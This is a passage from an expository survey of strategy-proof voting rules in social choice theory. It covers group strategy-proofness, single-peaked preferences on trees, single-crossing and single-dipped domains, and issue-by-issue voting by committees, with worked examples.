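Strategy-proofness only prevents a voter from gaining by misreporting alone. The median rules are also group strategy-proof, meaning that no group of voters can misreport together and obtain an outcome they all prefer. Suppose a group could move the outcome from *x* to some *y* on its right that every member prefers. Each member's peak must then lie to the right of *x*. Under a rule with *n* − 1 phantoms, at least *n* of the 2*n* − 1 ballots were at or to the left of *x*, and none of them came from the group. Those ballots do not change, so the median cannot move to the right of *x*. The same argument with left and right swapped shows that no group can gain by moving the outcome to the left. Similar reasoning shows that every min-max rule is group strategy-proof.

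On other domains, a group of voters may gain by misreporting together even when the rule is strategy-proof. This can happen in the earlier example of the town deciding about a library and a pool. There are two voters, and the town builds whatever at least one of them asks for. Voter 1 most wants the library alone, then nothing, then both, then the pool alone. Voter 2 has the same ranking with the library and pool swapped. Neither can gain by misreporting alone. But honest ballots lead to both buildings, and both voters would prefer the result if they each asked for nothing.

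Salvador Barberà, Dolors Berga and Bernardo Moreno (2010) showed that every strategy-proof rule is group strategy-proof when preferences satisfy sequential inclusion, a condition checked one profile at a time. For any two alternatives *y* and *z*, the condition compares the voters who prefer *y* to *z*, since they might conspire to replace *z* with *y*. Among these voters, *i* can go before *j* if *j* prefers *y* to everything that *i* ranks at or below *z*. The profile satisfies sequential inclusion if, for every *y* and *z*, at least one of any two such voters can go before the other and these comparisons contain no cycle.

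The conspirators can then submit their false ballots one at a time in a suitable order. After each change, strategy-proofness keeps the outcome among alternatives that all the remaining conspirators like less than *y*. The last conspirator therefore faces an outcome worse than *y* and can obtain *y* only by manipulating the rule single-handedly, which strategy-proofness rules out.

For single-peaked preferences, such an order is easy to find. If *y* lies to the left of *z*, the sets of alternatives that these voters rank at or below *z* are nested, and the voter with the smallest set comes first. No such order exists in the library example. Voter 1 ranks the pool alone, which is voter 2's favourite, below having both buildings, and the same is true of the library alone with the voters swapped.

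Sequential inclusion is a condition on individual profiles, so if it holds on a domain, it also holds on every smaller domain inside it. Barberà also gives a partial converse. If individual and group strategy-proofness coincide for all rules on a product domain and on every smaller product domain inside it, then every profile in the original domain satisfies sequential inclusion. When there are at most three alternatives, every profile satisfies the condition.

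### Symmetric preferences and ties

A strategy-proof rule remains strategy-proof when preferences are restricted further, and other rules can become strategy-proof. In *On Strategy-proofness and Symmetric Single-peakedness*, Massó and Moreno de Barreda (2011) assume that voters always prefer the alternative closer to their peak. Each voter's peak then determines their whole preference, so every rule is tops-only.

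The new rules can skip parts of the line. Suppose a town must place a bus stop along a road from 0 to 10, and a lake covers everything strictly between 4 and 8. The town takes the median peak and, if it lies in the lake, moves the stop to the nearer shore. With peaks at 2, 5 and 9, the median is 5 and the stop goes to 4. The middle voter could move it to 8 by reporting 7, but that is further from their peak than 4 is. If preferences did not have to be symmetric, this voter might prefer 8 and so have a reason to lie.

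The outcome can jump from one shore to the other only at the exact middle of the gap, because the voter whose peak decides the outcome must be indifferent between the two shores at that point. If the median is exactly 6, the town may choose either shore, provided that moving someone's peak to the right never switches the stop from 8 to 4. Massó and Moreno de Barreda prove that every strategy-proof rule on the symmetric domain is a min-max rule, possibly with such jumps.

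The jumps help when some alternatives are infeasible, but they rule out unanimity on the full line. If everyone wants the stop at 5, the rule still places it at 4. Requiring unanimity over the whole line leaves only Moulin's rules.

Indifference causes few difficulties as long as each voter has a single peak and is indifferent only between points on opposite sides of it. It causes more when voters can have a plateau, meaning several adjacent alternatives that tie for best. According to Weymark, Berga showed in 1998 that the strategy-proof, tops-only rules are then still min-max rules, applied to a point selected from each plateau in a strategy-proof way. But these rules can be inefficient. Suppose a rule uses the left end of each plateau and then picks the leftmost point. If one voter is equally happy with anything from 3 to 6 and the other has a peak at 6, the outcome is 3, even though 6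 would be better for the second voter and just as good for the first.

Berga and Moreno (2007), in *Strategic Requirements with Indifference*, compare the single-peaked and single-plateaued domains using a property called non-bossiness. A rule is non-bossy if nobody can change the outcome without changing how much they like it. With single peaks, the strategy-proof and non-bossy rules are exactly the min-max rules, so non-bossiness can replace the tops-only assumption. With plateaus, only constant rules are non-bossy. A voter whose plateau covers the whole line likes every outcome equally, so under a non-bossy rule the outcome cannot change when that voter switches to any other ballot. This is true of every voter, so no ballot affects the outcome. The noncorruptibility condition that Ritz used for Arrow's problem is weaker and does not have this consequence, because it forbids only changes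 in the outcome to which the voter is indifferent under both the old preferences and the new ones.

### Preferences on a tree

Structures other than a line also work, including trees. A tree is like a road network with no loops, where the alternatives are the junctions and exactly one path connects any two of them. An ordering is single-peaked on the tree if the voter prefers *x* to *y* whenever *x* lies on the path from the voter's peak to *y*. On a line, this is the usual definition.

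The simplest tree that is not a line has a centre *c* joined to three outer points, *x*, *y* and *z*. An ordering is single-peaked on this tree whenever *c* is first or second, which allows 12 of the 24 possible orderings, compared with 8 on a line. The outer points can appear in any relative order, so majority voting over them can cycle. If three voters have the orderings *xcyz*, *yczx* and *zcxy*, then *x* beats *y*, *y* beats *z* and *z* beats *x*, but *c* beats each of them by two votes to one.

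Gabrielle Demange showed in 1982 that a tree always has such a winner if the number of voters is odd. We can find it by starting at any alternative and repeatedly stepping into whichever branch leading away contains more than half the peaks, until no branch does. The voters with peaks outside any given branch then form a majority, and they all prefer the final alternative to everything in that branch.

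The rule that selects this winner is group strategy-proof. Suppose a group could, by changing its ballots, replace the winner *x* with some *y* that all its members prefer. The majority who prefer *x* to *y* are outside the group and have not changed their ballots, so *y* still loses to *x* and cannot be the new winner.

Choosing a winner and constructing a social ordering therefore differ more on trees than on lines. On the tree with three outer points, those points form a free triple, so any rule for constructing a social ordering that meets Arrow's independence and Pareto conditions has a dictator over them. A rule that only chooses a winner can still treat all voters equally.

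Vladimir Danilov studied the structure of strategy-proof rules on trees in 1994, and James Schummer and Rakesh Vohra characterized them in 2002. Bhattacharya and Pramanik (2026) explain in *A simple characterization of single-peaked domains* that Schummer and Vohra assign a generalized median rule to each path in the tree and require these rules to be consistent with one another. This describes all the strategy-proof rules that can select every alternative, but only implicitly.

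### Recognizing single-peaked preferences

Sometimes no axis is obvious, and the question is whether any arrangement of the alternatives would make a given profile single-peaked. Trying every arrangement is slow. Ballester and Haeringer (2010), in *A characterization of the single-peaked domain*, show that it is enough to check two conditions on small parts of the profile:

1. Among any three alternatives, at least one is never the worst of the three for any voter.
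2. There are no two voters and four alternatives such that one voter ranks *x* above *y* above *z*, the other ranks *z* above *y* above *x*, and both prefer *w* to *y*.

Single-peaked profiles satisfy condition 1 because no voter ranks the middle one of three alternatives on the axis last. They also satisfy condition 2. If two voters rank *x*, *y* and *z* in opposite orders with *y* in the middle, then *y* lies between *x* and *z* on the axis. Everything that the voter who favours *x* prefers to *y* is on *x*'s side of *y*, and everything that the other voter prefers to *y* is on *z*'s side. The two voters therefore cannot both prefer *w* to *y*, since *w* would have to be on both sides of *y*.

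To show that the conditions are also sufficient, Ballester and Haeringer build the axis from the outside in. By condition 1, at most two different alternatives come last across all the ballots. They place these at the ends of the axis and remove them from the ballots. They then place the alternatives that now come last next to the ends, and repeat until every alternative has a position. Condition 2 ensures that these placements can be combined on a single axis.

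Condition 1 was already familiar from work on majority cycles, and Ken-ichi Inada had shown in 1964 that it does not imply single-peakedness when there are more than three alternatives. Inada's counterexample had four voters. Ballester and Haeringer noticed that two of them were redundant. For example, the orderings *dabc* and *dcba* satisfy condition 1, because two voters can put at most two alternatives last. They violate condition 2, since both voters prefer *d* to *b*, and no line accommodates them. (A tree does, if *d* is at its centre.)

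The test applies to one profile at a time, and different profiles that pass it may need different axes, so the set of all profiles that pass is not a product domain. Moulin's theorem requires the same axis for every profile. Barberà and colleagues cite a result by Elizabeth Penn, John Patty and Sean Gailmard that a form of group strategy-proofness is unattainable on the larger domain of all profiles that pass. Majority voting produces no cycle at any of these profiles, so the problem is only one of incentives.

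### Extreme rules

Bhattacharya and Pramanik characterize single-peaked domains by the rules that are strategy-proof on them. Their theorem concerns extreme rules, which can be defined on any tree. A leaf of the tree is an alternative with only one neighbour. The extreme rule for a leaf takes the smallest connected part of the tree that contains all the voters' peaks and selects the alternative in it that is closest to that leaf. A line has two leaves, and its extreme rules select the leftmost and the rightmost peak.

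Extreme rules are anonymous and unanimous whatever the voters' preferences, but they are not always strategy-proof. Bhattacharya and Pramanik consider minimally rich domains, in which every alternative is the peak of some admissible ordering. They prove that, on such a domain, all the extreme rules on a given tree are strategy-proof if and only if every admissible ordering is single-peaked on that tree.

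To see why single-peakedness is necessary, suppose that an admissible ordering has its peak at *t* but ranks *a* above *b*, even though *b* lies on the path from *t* to *a*. Choose a leaf beyond *a*, or *a* itself if it is a leaf. Let one voter have this ordering and all the others have their peak at *b*. The peaks span the path from *t* to *b*, and *b* is the point on it closest to the leaf, so *b* wins. If the first voter instead reports *a* as their peak, the peaks span the path from *a* to *b*, and *a* wins. That voter prefers *a* to *b*, so the extreme rule for that leaf is manipulable.

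For the converse, fix the ballots of all voters but one, and let *z* be the outcome that the extreme rule would select from those ballots alone. The remaining voter can only move the outcome from *z* towards the leaf, so every outcome the voter can reach lies on the path from *z* to the leaf. An honest report produces the point where the route from the voter's peak first meets this path. The route from the peak to any other point on the path passes through that point, so by single-peakedness the voter prefers it to all the others and has no reason to lie.

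On a single-peaked domain the extreme rules are also efficient, because the part of the tree that the peaks span is the set of Pareto-efficient alternatives. If all orderings are admissible and the tree is not a line, no extreme rule is efficient.

The theorem requires all the extreme rules to be strategy-proof. Take three alternatives on the line *a*, *b*, *c*, and add *acb* to the four single-peaked orderings, as in the earlier example of a larger domain that escapes Arrow's theorem. Selecting the leftmost peak is still strategy-proof, because a voter with the new ordering always gets *a*. But selecting the rightmost peak no longer is, because if everyone else's peak is *b*, this voter can get *c* instead of *b* by reporting *c* as their peak. So a domain can support one anonymous, unanimous and strategy-proof rule without being single-peaked on the line. A weaker condition, semi-single-peakedness,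 guarantees that such a rule exists.

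## Single-crossing and single-dipped preferences

Single-peakedness restricts each ordering separately, once the line is fixed. Another way to avoid dictatorship is to restrict how the voters' orderings relate to one another.

Suppose a town chooses a low, medium or high tax rate (*a*, *b* or *c*) to pay for its public schools, and families can buy private schooling instead. A fairly rich family might like the low rate best and the medium rate least. At the low rate it happily goes private, and at the high rate the public school is good enough to use, but at the medium rate it pays for both. Its ordering is *acb*, which is not single-peaked on the line from *a* to *c*. With three other types of family, the town looks like this:

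| Family | Ordering | *a* or *b*? | *a* or *c*? | *b* or *c*? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richest | *abc* | *a* | *a* | *b* |
| Fairly rich | *acb* | *a* | *a* | *c* |
| Fairly poor | *cab* | *a* | *c* | *c* |
| Poorest | *cba* | *b* | *c* | *c* |

As you read down each of the last three columns, the answer changes once, from the lower rate to the higher one. This is the single-crossing property. A set of orderings is single-crossing if the alternatives can be arranged on a line and the orderings in a list so that, whenever an ordering ranks *y* above an alternative *x* to the left of *y*, every later ordering also ranks *y* above *x*.

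In some economic models, the single-crossing property follows from more basic assumptions. Saporiti (2008), in *Strategy-Proofness and Single-Crossing*, works through a simple model where a tax at rate *t* pays for equal grants to everyone, and a higher rate lowers everyone's earnings by the same amount. A person's payoff is *g*(*t*) + (1 − *t*)*d*, where *g*(*t*) is the payoff of someone with average earnings and *d* is how much more than average the person earns. Raising the rate from *t* to *t*′ changes the payoff by *g*(*t*′) − *g*(*t*) − (*t*′ − *t*)*d*. This change is larger when *d* is smaller, so if one person gains from the increase, everyone who earns less also gains.

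Neither single-crossing nor single-peakedness implies the other. The town's orderings are single-crossing, but each of the three rates comes last in at least one of them, so they are not single-peaked on any line. Saporiti (2009), in *Strategy-proofness and single-crossing*, gives an example of single-peaked orderings that are not single-crossing. It is equivalent to *bcda*, *dcba* and *cbad*, which are all single-peaked on the line *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*. In a single-crossing list, the middle ordering must agree with the other two wherever they agree with each other. But only *bcda* ranks *b* above *c*, only *dcba* ranks *d* above *b*, and only *cbad* ranks *a* above *d*, so none of them can go in the middle.

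Single-crossing sets are also much smaller. Each step down the list must reverse at least one pair, and no pair can reverse twice, so with *m* alternatives the list has at most *m*(*m* − 1)/2 + 1 orderings. For ten alternatives the limit is 46, compared with 512 single-peaked orderings. For four it is seven, and removing either *bcda* or *cbad* from the eight single-peaked orderings leaves a single-crossing set of seven.

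### The median voter's ordering

If an odd number of voters are arranged in the order of the list, then for any two alternatives, the supporters of one are all at one end and the supporters of the other are all at the other end. The side that includes the median voter is the majority, so majority voting ranks every pair as the median voter does and cannot produce a cycle.

When preferences are single-peaked, the median voter's peak wins, but the full majority ordering may differ from every voter's ordering. With the three single-peaked orderings above, the majority ordering is *cbda*, which no voter holds.

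This result, which Paul Rothstein called the Representative Voter Theorem, assumes honest voting. Saporiti and Fernando Tohmé showed in 2006 that selecting the median peak is also strategy-proof, even against groups. Their result applies when the single-crossing set is fixed and each voter may report any ordering in it, so that the domain is a product.

### Saporiti's theorem

In the 2009 paper, Saporiti finds all the anonymous and unanimous rules that are strategy-proof when the single-crossing set is maximal, meaning that no ordering can be added without violating single-crossing. As in Moulin's theorem, each rule selects the median of the *n* voters' peaks and *n* − 1 fixed ballots, but here each fixed ballot must be at the peak of some admissible ordering. Saporiti calls these peak rules.

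To see why they are strategy-proof, suppose the town's rule selects the rate *x*, and take a voter whose favourite rate is lower. Changing their ballot can only raise the rate. Because *x* is a peak, some type of family likes it best. The voter must be richer than that type, since anyone poorer would also prefer *x* to all lower rates. That type prefers *x* to all higher rates, so anyone richer does too, and the voter has no reason to raise the rate. The same argument works in reverse for voters whose favourite rate is higher than *x*.

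The argument fails if a fixed ballot is at an alternative that is nobody's peak. Suppose the voters are the richest family, a fairly rich family and the poorest family, and the fixed ballots are at *b* and *c*. The five ballots in order are *a*, *a*, *b*, *c*, *c*, so the medium rate wins. The fairly rich family likes that rate least, so it gains by reporting *c* as its peak, which changes the ballots to *a*, *b*, *c*, *c*, *c* and makes the high rate win.

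The ends of the line are always available for fixed ballots, because a maximal set contains both the ordering that ranks the alternatives from left to right and its reverse. If all the fixed ballots are at the ends, the rule selects the peak at a chosen position from the left, such as the leftmost or the second. In the town, where only *a* and *c* are peaks, no other rules qualify. The 2008 version of the paper stated that this holds in general, but it does not. The four single-peaked orderings of three alternatives also form a maximal single-crossing set, and there both Moulin's theorem and the published theorem allow a fixed ballot at *b*.

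Moulin's family is larger because every alternative is a peak on the full single-peaked domain, so the fixed ballots can be placed at any alternative. With three voters and three alternatives, there are six ways to place two fixed ballots, but only three in the town. Depending on the rule, the high rate wins if at least one, at least two or all three of the voters have it as their peak. Otherwise the low rate wins, so the medium rate never does. Saporiti proves more generally that voters' preferences are single-peaked over the alternatives that a peak rule can select. The rules prevent manipulation by never choosing the alternatives that violate single-peakedness. Every peak rule is still Pareto efficient on these domains.

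The theorem requires the set to be maximal. For example, if the town has two voters, and each can only be the richest or the poorest type, it can adopt the medium rate *b* whenever they disagree. That rule is anonymous, unanimous and strategy-proof, although *b* is neither type's peak.

Saporiti shows that, when voters' true preferences belong to the set, no voter can benefit under a peak rule by submitting a false ordering, even one from outside the set.

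### Top monotonicity

The argument for peak rules used single-crossing only to show that, if *x* is a voter's peak, anyone whose own peak is on one side of *x* prefers *x* to everything on the other side. Under single-peakedness this is true of every *x*, peak or not. Barberà and Moreno (2011), in *Top monotonicity*, turned this shared property into a condition on profiles. When there are no ties, a profile is top monotonic if the alternatives can be placed on a line so that the property holds for every voter's peak.

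This is enough for a median voter result. The median peak is some voter's peak, so with an odd number of voters it is the Condorcet winner, by the same argument as under single-peakedness.

The other alternatives may still form cycles. A working paper version, Barberà and Moreno's *Top Monotonicity* (2008), has an example with three voters whose orderings amount to *abdc*, *dcab* and *dbca*. The only peaks, *a* and *d*, are the two ends of the line *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, so the profile is top monotonic. Two voters rank *d* first, so it wins, but *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c* and *c* beats *a*.

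Barberà and Moreno's theorem is about majority winners, not manipulation, but the argument for peak rules still applies. If a fixed set of orderings has the property on one line, counting the peaks of all its orderings, every peak rule is strategy-proof when voters choose their ballots from that set. Other rules may be strategy-proof as well, such as the compromise on the medium rate when the set contains only the richest and poorest types, which also has the property.

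If the domain instead consists of all top monotonic profiles, different profiles may need different lines, and a voter's new ballot can produce a profile outside the domain. Selecting the Condorcet winner is still strategy-proof with an odd number of voters, by the same argument as on a tree. But without a common line, medians with fixed ballots are no longer well defined.

On a minimally rich domain, every alternative is a peak, so top monotonicity on a common line and single-crossing both reduce to single-peakedness. They allow preferences that are not single-peaked only when some alternatives are nobody's favourite. Barberà and Moreno find such alternatives in models of public services with a private substitute, where everyone's ideal tax rate is either zero or fairly high.

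### Single-dipped preferences

The town's four orderings are also the single-dipped orderings on the line *a*, *b*, *c*. An ordering is single-dipped if it has a worst alternative, the dip, and alternatives get better as one moves away from the dip in either direction. *Strategy-Proof Set-Valued Choice on Single-Dipped Domains* (Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Khare, 2026) gives the example of choosing where along a line to put a landfill or a prison, when everyone wants it far away. Barberà and colleagues point out that voters who favour extremist candidates may also have such preferences.

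Reversing a single-dipped ordering makes it single-peaked, so majority voting among an odd number of voters has no cycles here either. But strategy-proof rules are far more limited here than on the single-peaked domain. A voter's favourite site is always one of the two ends, and if all single-dipped orderings are allowed, a strategy-proof rule can select at most two different sites across all preference profiles.

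To see why, suppose a rule can select three or more sites along a road. Let *w* be the westernmost of them and *e* the easternmost, and let *m* be a site between them that wins at some profile.

1. Voters whose dip is at *m* or further east rank only sites to the east below *m*. Let them switch to the ordering that ranks all sites from west to east. Everything they ranked below *m* is still below it, so *m* still wins. Let the other voters switch to the ordering from east to west, which leaves *m* the winner for the same reason. There are now two camps. Neither is empty, because if all the voters agreed, *w* or *e* would win.
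2. Now let the western camp switch to an ordering with its dip at *m* that ranks *w* above *e*. The winner must be *e*. The camp cannot obtain anything west of *m*, or it would have had a reason to lie in step 1. It can obtain *e* by copying the eastern camp's ballot, and among the sites from *m* eastwards it now likes *e* best.
3. In the same way, if only the eastern camp switches to an ordering with its dip at *m*, and it ranks *e* above *w*, then *w* wins.
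4. Finally, let both camps switch. Starting from step 2, the eastern camp's favourite is *e* before and after its switch, so *e* still wins. Starting from step 3, *w* still wins by the same reasoning. Both cannot be true.

(The argument treats each camp as one voter. This is legitimate because, if its members all gained by switching together, at least one of them would gain at their own turn when they switched one by one.)

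If the rule is also unanimous, the two sites must be the ends of the road. Manjunath (2014), in *Efficient and strategy-proof social choice when preferences are single-dipped*, characterizes the unanimous and strategy-proof rules, which specify which groups of voters are strong enough to secure a given end. With anonymity, this becomes a quota: the prison goes to the eastern end if enough voters prefer it there, and otherwise to the western end. These rules are group strategy-proof, but they exclude compromise. If one voter lives at each end of the road, every site along it is Pareto efficient, yet only the two ends can win. (If the outcome may be a set of sites, both ends can be chosen together.)

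A smaller domain can allow more outcomes. As Basu Mallik and colleagues report, Wilfried Peremans and Ton Storcken showed in 1999 that with *n* voters a strategy-proof rule can select at most 2^*n* alternatives on any domain of single-dipped orderings. The limit is attainable. Suppose two voters must choose among four sites, and each can rank them only from west to east or from east to west. The rule selects the westernmost site if neither voter favours the east, the second site if only voter 1 does, the third if only voter 2 does, and the easternmost if both do. A voter who lies can only move the outcome away from the end they favour, so the rule is strategy-proof with four possible outcomes. The proof above does not apply because it needs orderings with a dip at *m*. Shrinking the domain further does not always allow more outcomes, since a domain with only one ordering has only one profile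 and hence only one outcome.

Some facilities attract some people and repel others. *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) studies rules for siting such a facility when everyone knows which voters have single-peaked preferences and which have single-dipped ones, but not where the peaks and dips are. The voters with peaks can narrow the choice to one site or to two neighbouring sites in the rule's range, and if two remain, the dips help decide between them. An efficient and strategy-proof rule of this kind may be able to select every site, or only the two ends. Panda, Pramanik and Saxena (2026) show in *Local Strategy-proofness and Dictatorship* that every unanimous and strategy-proof rule is dictatorial if any voter may report either type of ordering on the same line. With three alternatives this follows directly from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem,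 because the two types together make up all six orderings.

Öztürk, Peters and Storcken (2012), in *On the location of public bads*, study where to put a nuisance in a polygon when every voter wants it as far as possible from their own dip. The result depends on how many points are the unique farthest point from somewhere in the polygon. Every strategy-proof and Pareto efficient rule is dictatorial unless there are exactly two such points, or exactly four that form a rectangle. An equilateral triangle has three, one at each corner, so it admits only dictatorships. A rectangle has four, also at its corners, and voters can choose among them by voting separately on north or south and on east or west.

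## Choices on several issues at once

Separate votes on north or south and on east or west work in a rectangle because a voter's view on one question does not depend on the answer to the other. Many larger decisions have the same structure. Suppose a club may admit any number of candidates, including none. With ten candidates, it must choose among 1,024 possible sets. If members could rank these sets in any order, the only strategy-proof rules would be dictatorships and rules with at most two outcomes, by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

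### Voting by committees

A member has separable preferences if adding a candidate to a set improves it exactly when the member prefers electing that candidate alone to electing nobody. Each candidate is then good or bad for the member, whoever else gets in, and the member's favourite set contains all the good ones. Preferences are additive if the member gives each candidate a positive or negative value and ranks sets by their totals. Additive preferences are always separable, but with three or more candidates, separable preferences need not be additive. Barberà, Massó and Neme (2005), in *Voting by Committees under Constraints*, give a separable ordering that no candidate values can produce, because it ranks *x* alone above *y* alone but *y* and *z* together above *x* and *z* together.

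Under voting by committees, each candidate has a list of winning coalitions, and a winning coalition still wins if more members join it. Every member names their favourite set of candidates, and a candidate is elected if the members who named that candidate form a winning coalition. Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou (1991), in *Voting by Committees*, prove that these rules are exactly the strategy-proof ones under which any set of candidates can be elected, whether all separable preferences are admissible or only additive ones.

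These rules are strategy-proof because a vote on *x* affects only *x*, and the member wants *x* in or out regardless of the other results.

The harder step in proving the converse is showing that the outcome depends only on the members' favourite sets. Once that is shown, the rest of the proof is short. Suppose a member who names *x* changes the other names on their ballot, and this causes *x* to drop out. The new ballot is honest for someone whose favourite set is the one it names and who cares more about *x* than about all the other candidates together. That person would gain by submitting the old ballot, which contradicts strategy-proofness. A similar argument, with someone who cares most about keeping *x* out, covers ballots that do not name *x*. So whether *x* is admitted can depend only on the votes for and against *x*. An extra vote for *x* also cannot keep *x* out, because a member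 who cares most about admitting *x* would then withhold that vote.

With anonymity, only the number of votes matters, so each candidate has a quota between 1 and *n*. If the rule also treats all candidates alike, they share a single quota, which leaves just *n* rules. A quota of 1 lets any member bring in anyone, and a quota of *n* gives every member a veto. (Neutrality between admitting and rejecting a candidate is a further requirement. Only simple majority voting with an odd number of members meets it.)

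### Issues with more than two options

A town might have to set a parks budget and a roads budget, so that each alternative is a point with two coordinates. Border and Jordan (1981), in *Straightforward Elections, Unanimity, and Phantom Voters*, study such choices for any number of issues. In their basic case, a voter with ideal point *p* has the utility

−Σ *a*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ − *p*ⱼ)²,

where the positive weights *a*ⱼ reflect how much the voter cares about each issue. They prove that every strategy-proof and unanimous rule splits into separate rules for the individual issues. The parks budget depends only on the voters' ideal parks budgets, and the roads budget only on their ideal roads budgets. Each of these rules must itself be strategy-proof and unanimous, so Moulin's min-max formula describes it.

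The voters need not have equal power. Border and Jordan mention a consortium of oil companies in Iran that adopted such a rule in 1954 for a single issue, its total annual output. Each company's vote had a fixed weight. The consortium chose the highest output for which companies with at least 70% of the total weight had voted for that much or more.

The result depends on separability. Suppose a voter's ideal budgets are 5 for parks and 5 for roads, but overspending on one makes the voter want to spend less on the other. Let the voter's utility be −(*d*² + *de* + *e*²), where *d* and *e* are the amounts by which the parks and roads budgets exceed the ideal. The other two voters have ideal points (2, 7) and (8, 7), and the town takes the median on each issue. If everyone votes honestly, the outcome is (5, 7) and the first voter's utility is −4. If the first voter instead reports 4 for parks,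 the outcome is (4, 7) and that voter's utility rises to −3. Border and Jordan prove that if quadratic preferences may include even small interactions like this one, every strategy-proof and unanimous rule is dictatorial.

The median rules do not require full separability, however. *Generalized median voter schemes and committees* (Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti, 1993) extends single-peakedness to several dimensions with a weaker condition. The distance between two points is the sum of their differences on each issue. The minimal box of two points contains every point *z* such that going from one to the other via *z* is no longer than going directly. With two issues, this is the rectangle with the two points at opposite corners. A preference is multidimensionally single-peaked if the voter prefers *z* to *y* whenever *z* is a point other than *y* in the minimal box of the peak and *y*.

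When every issue has two options, this condition is equivalent to separability. With more options, it allows some interaction between issues. For example, a voter with peak (5, 5) may prefer (4, 5) to (6, 5) but (6, 7) to (4, 7), because 4 and 6 lie on opposite sides of the peak on the first issue. The voter who misreported the parks budget violates the condition, because that voter prefers (4, 7) to (5, 7) even though (5, 7) is in the minimal box of (5, 5) and (4, 7).

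On the domain of all multidimensionally single-peaked preferences over a finite grid, a rule that can select every alternative is strategy-proof if and only if it applies a generalized median rule to each issue. The rules for different issues can be quite different. Barberà, in *Strategy-proof rules for the choice of multiattribute alternatives*, gives an example with three voters, three options on one issue and four on the other. The outcome takes the median of all three votes on the first issue and the lower of voter 1's and voter 2's votes on the second:

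| Voter 1's peak | Voter 2's peak | Voter 3's peak | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (2, 4) | (3, 4) | (2, 1) |
| (3, 3) | (2, 3) | (3, 1) | (3, 3) |
| (1, 3) | (3, 2) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |

Rules can split in this way even when the options on an issue have no natural order. Le Breton and Sen (1999), in *Separable Preferences, Strategyproofness, and Decomposability*, prove that strategy-proof rules decompose issue by issue on any sufficiently rich product domain of separable strict orderings. But if voters may rank three or more options on an issue in any order, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to that issue by itself, and one voter dictates the choice. Different voters may dictate different issues. For example, one member could choose the colour of the clubhouse and another its name.

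### The cost in efficiency

Voting on each issue separately takes no account of how strongly people feel. Suppose three voters consider three projects, and each voter values one project at +3 and the other two at −1:

| | Project 1 | Project 2 | Project 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | +3 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Voter 2 | −1 | +3 | −1 | +1 |
| Voter 3 | −1 | −1 | +3 | +1 |

Each project gets one vote out of three, so majority voting rejects them all and everyone ends up with 0. If everyone voted for all three projects, all three would pass and everyone would get +1. This rule, like the one for the library and the pool, is therefore not group strategy-proof.

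Two voters can do even better together. If voters 1 and 2 both support projects 1 and 2, those projects pass, and each of the pair gets +2 while voter 3 gets −2. But voter 1 would then gain by secretly dropping project 2, which leaves only project 1 and a value of +3. The agreement among all three voters is also unstable. If voters 1 and 2 return to their honest ballots while voter 3 still votes for everything, project 3 fails, voters 1 and 2 get +2 each, and neither has any reason to change their ballot again. In *Single-Peakedness and Coalition-Proofness*, Peleg and Sudhölter (1998) prove that multidimensional generalized median rules are coalition-proof. This property is weaker than group strategy-proofness because it disregards agreements that part of the group would break in this way. Coalition-proofness gives no protection if voters can make binding agreements.

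The inefficiency requires at least three projects. With two projects and an odd number of voters, the majority on one project and the majority on the other must share a voter. That voter gets their favourite outcome, so no alternative can be better for everyone. Three majorities need not share a voter, and in the example they do not. Other quotas do not solve the problem. Ju (2001) recounts in *A Characterization of Strategy-Proof Voting Rules for Separable Weak Orderings* that Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou showed that with three or more projects, dictatorships are the only efficient rules that use voting by committees.

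Ju also lets voters be indifferent to a project, which makes more rules strategy-proof. For instance, a project might pass if its supporters outnumber its opponents, ignoring indifferent voters. The rules in Ju's main result use only whether each voter considers each project good, bad or indifferent, and the decision on a project never depends on the preferences of voters who are indifferent to it. For each project, such a rule specifies which groups of supporters prevail against which groups of opponents. The only efficient rules of this kind are serial dictatorships, in which one voter narrows the outcomes to their favourites, the next voter chooses among those, and so on.

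### When some combinations are infeasible

The club may not have room for everyone. If there are two candidates, *x* and *y*, and only one place, the feasible outcomes are admitting *x*, admitting *y* and admitting nobody.

If no member would want to admit both even with room for two, separable preferences are single-peaked on a line with *x* at one end, *y* at the other and admitting nobody in the middle. For example, a member whose ideal is *x* alone considers *y* bad, and so ranks *x* first, admitting nobody second and *y* last. The club can vote on each candidate separately as long as both can never pass, so every winning coalition for *x* must share a member with every winning coalition for *y*. If the club uses quotas, the two quotas must add up to more than the number of members.

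Barberà, Massó and Neme generalized this requirement in 1997 and called it the intersection property. In their setting, the feasible alternatives are some of the points on a grid, and each voter's peak is feasible. A rule that can select every feasible alternative is strategy-proof exactly when it is a generalized median rule with the intersection property, which guarantees a feasible outcome. *Strategy-Proof Voting on Compact Ranges* (Barberà, Massó and Serizawa, 1998) extends the result to continuous regions that need not be rectangular, a case Border and Jordan had left open.

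The assumption that ideals are feasible is strong. A member may well like both candidates, and would then rank *x* and *y*, in either order, above admitting nobody. All six orderings of the three outcomes become possible, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies again. With majority voting among three members, for example, one member might want both candidates but prefer *x*, while another votes for *y* and the third votes for nobody. If the first member votes for *x*, nobody is admitted. That member does better by voting for *y*, who is then admitted.

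In the 2005 paper, Barberà and colleagues drop the assumption. They divide the candidates into the smallest groups such that any feasible choice within one group is compatible with any feasible choice in the others. With additive preferences, the club can decide on each group separately. Members can vote when a group offers only two possibilities, such as admitting *r* alone or *s* and *q* together, but a group with three or more possibilities requires a dictator. When members may have any separable preferences, deciding on such groups separately no longer works in general, because whether a member prefers *r* to *s* and *q* together may depend on whether *t* gets in.

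### Properties and medians

A single theorem covers clubs, lines, trees and grids. In *The Structure of Strategy-Proof Social Choice*, Nehring and Puppe describe the alternatives by properties that each alternative either has or lacks. In the club, these include "*a* gets in" and "*a* stays out" for each candidate *a*. On a line, they include "at least 4" and "at most 3". An alternative *y* lies between *x* and *z* if it has every property that *x* and *z* share. On a line this is the usual notion of betweenness, and on a grid the alternatives between two points form the smallest box containing both. A preference is single-peaked if the voter prefers *y* to *z* whenever *y* is different from *z* and lies between *z* and the peak.

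The unrestricted domain also fits this description. If the only properties are being equal to x and being different from x, for each alternative x, then no alternative lies between two others, so every ordering is single-peaked.

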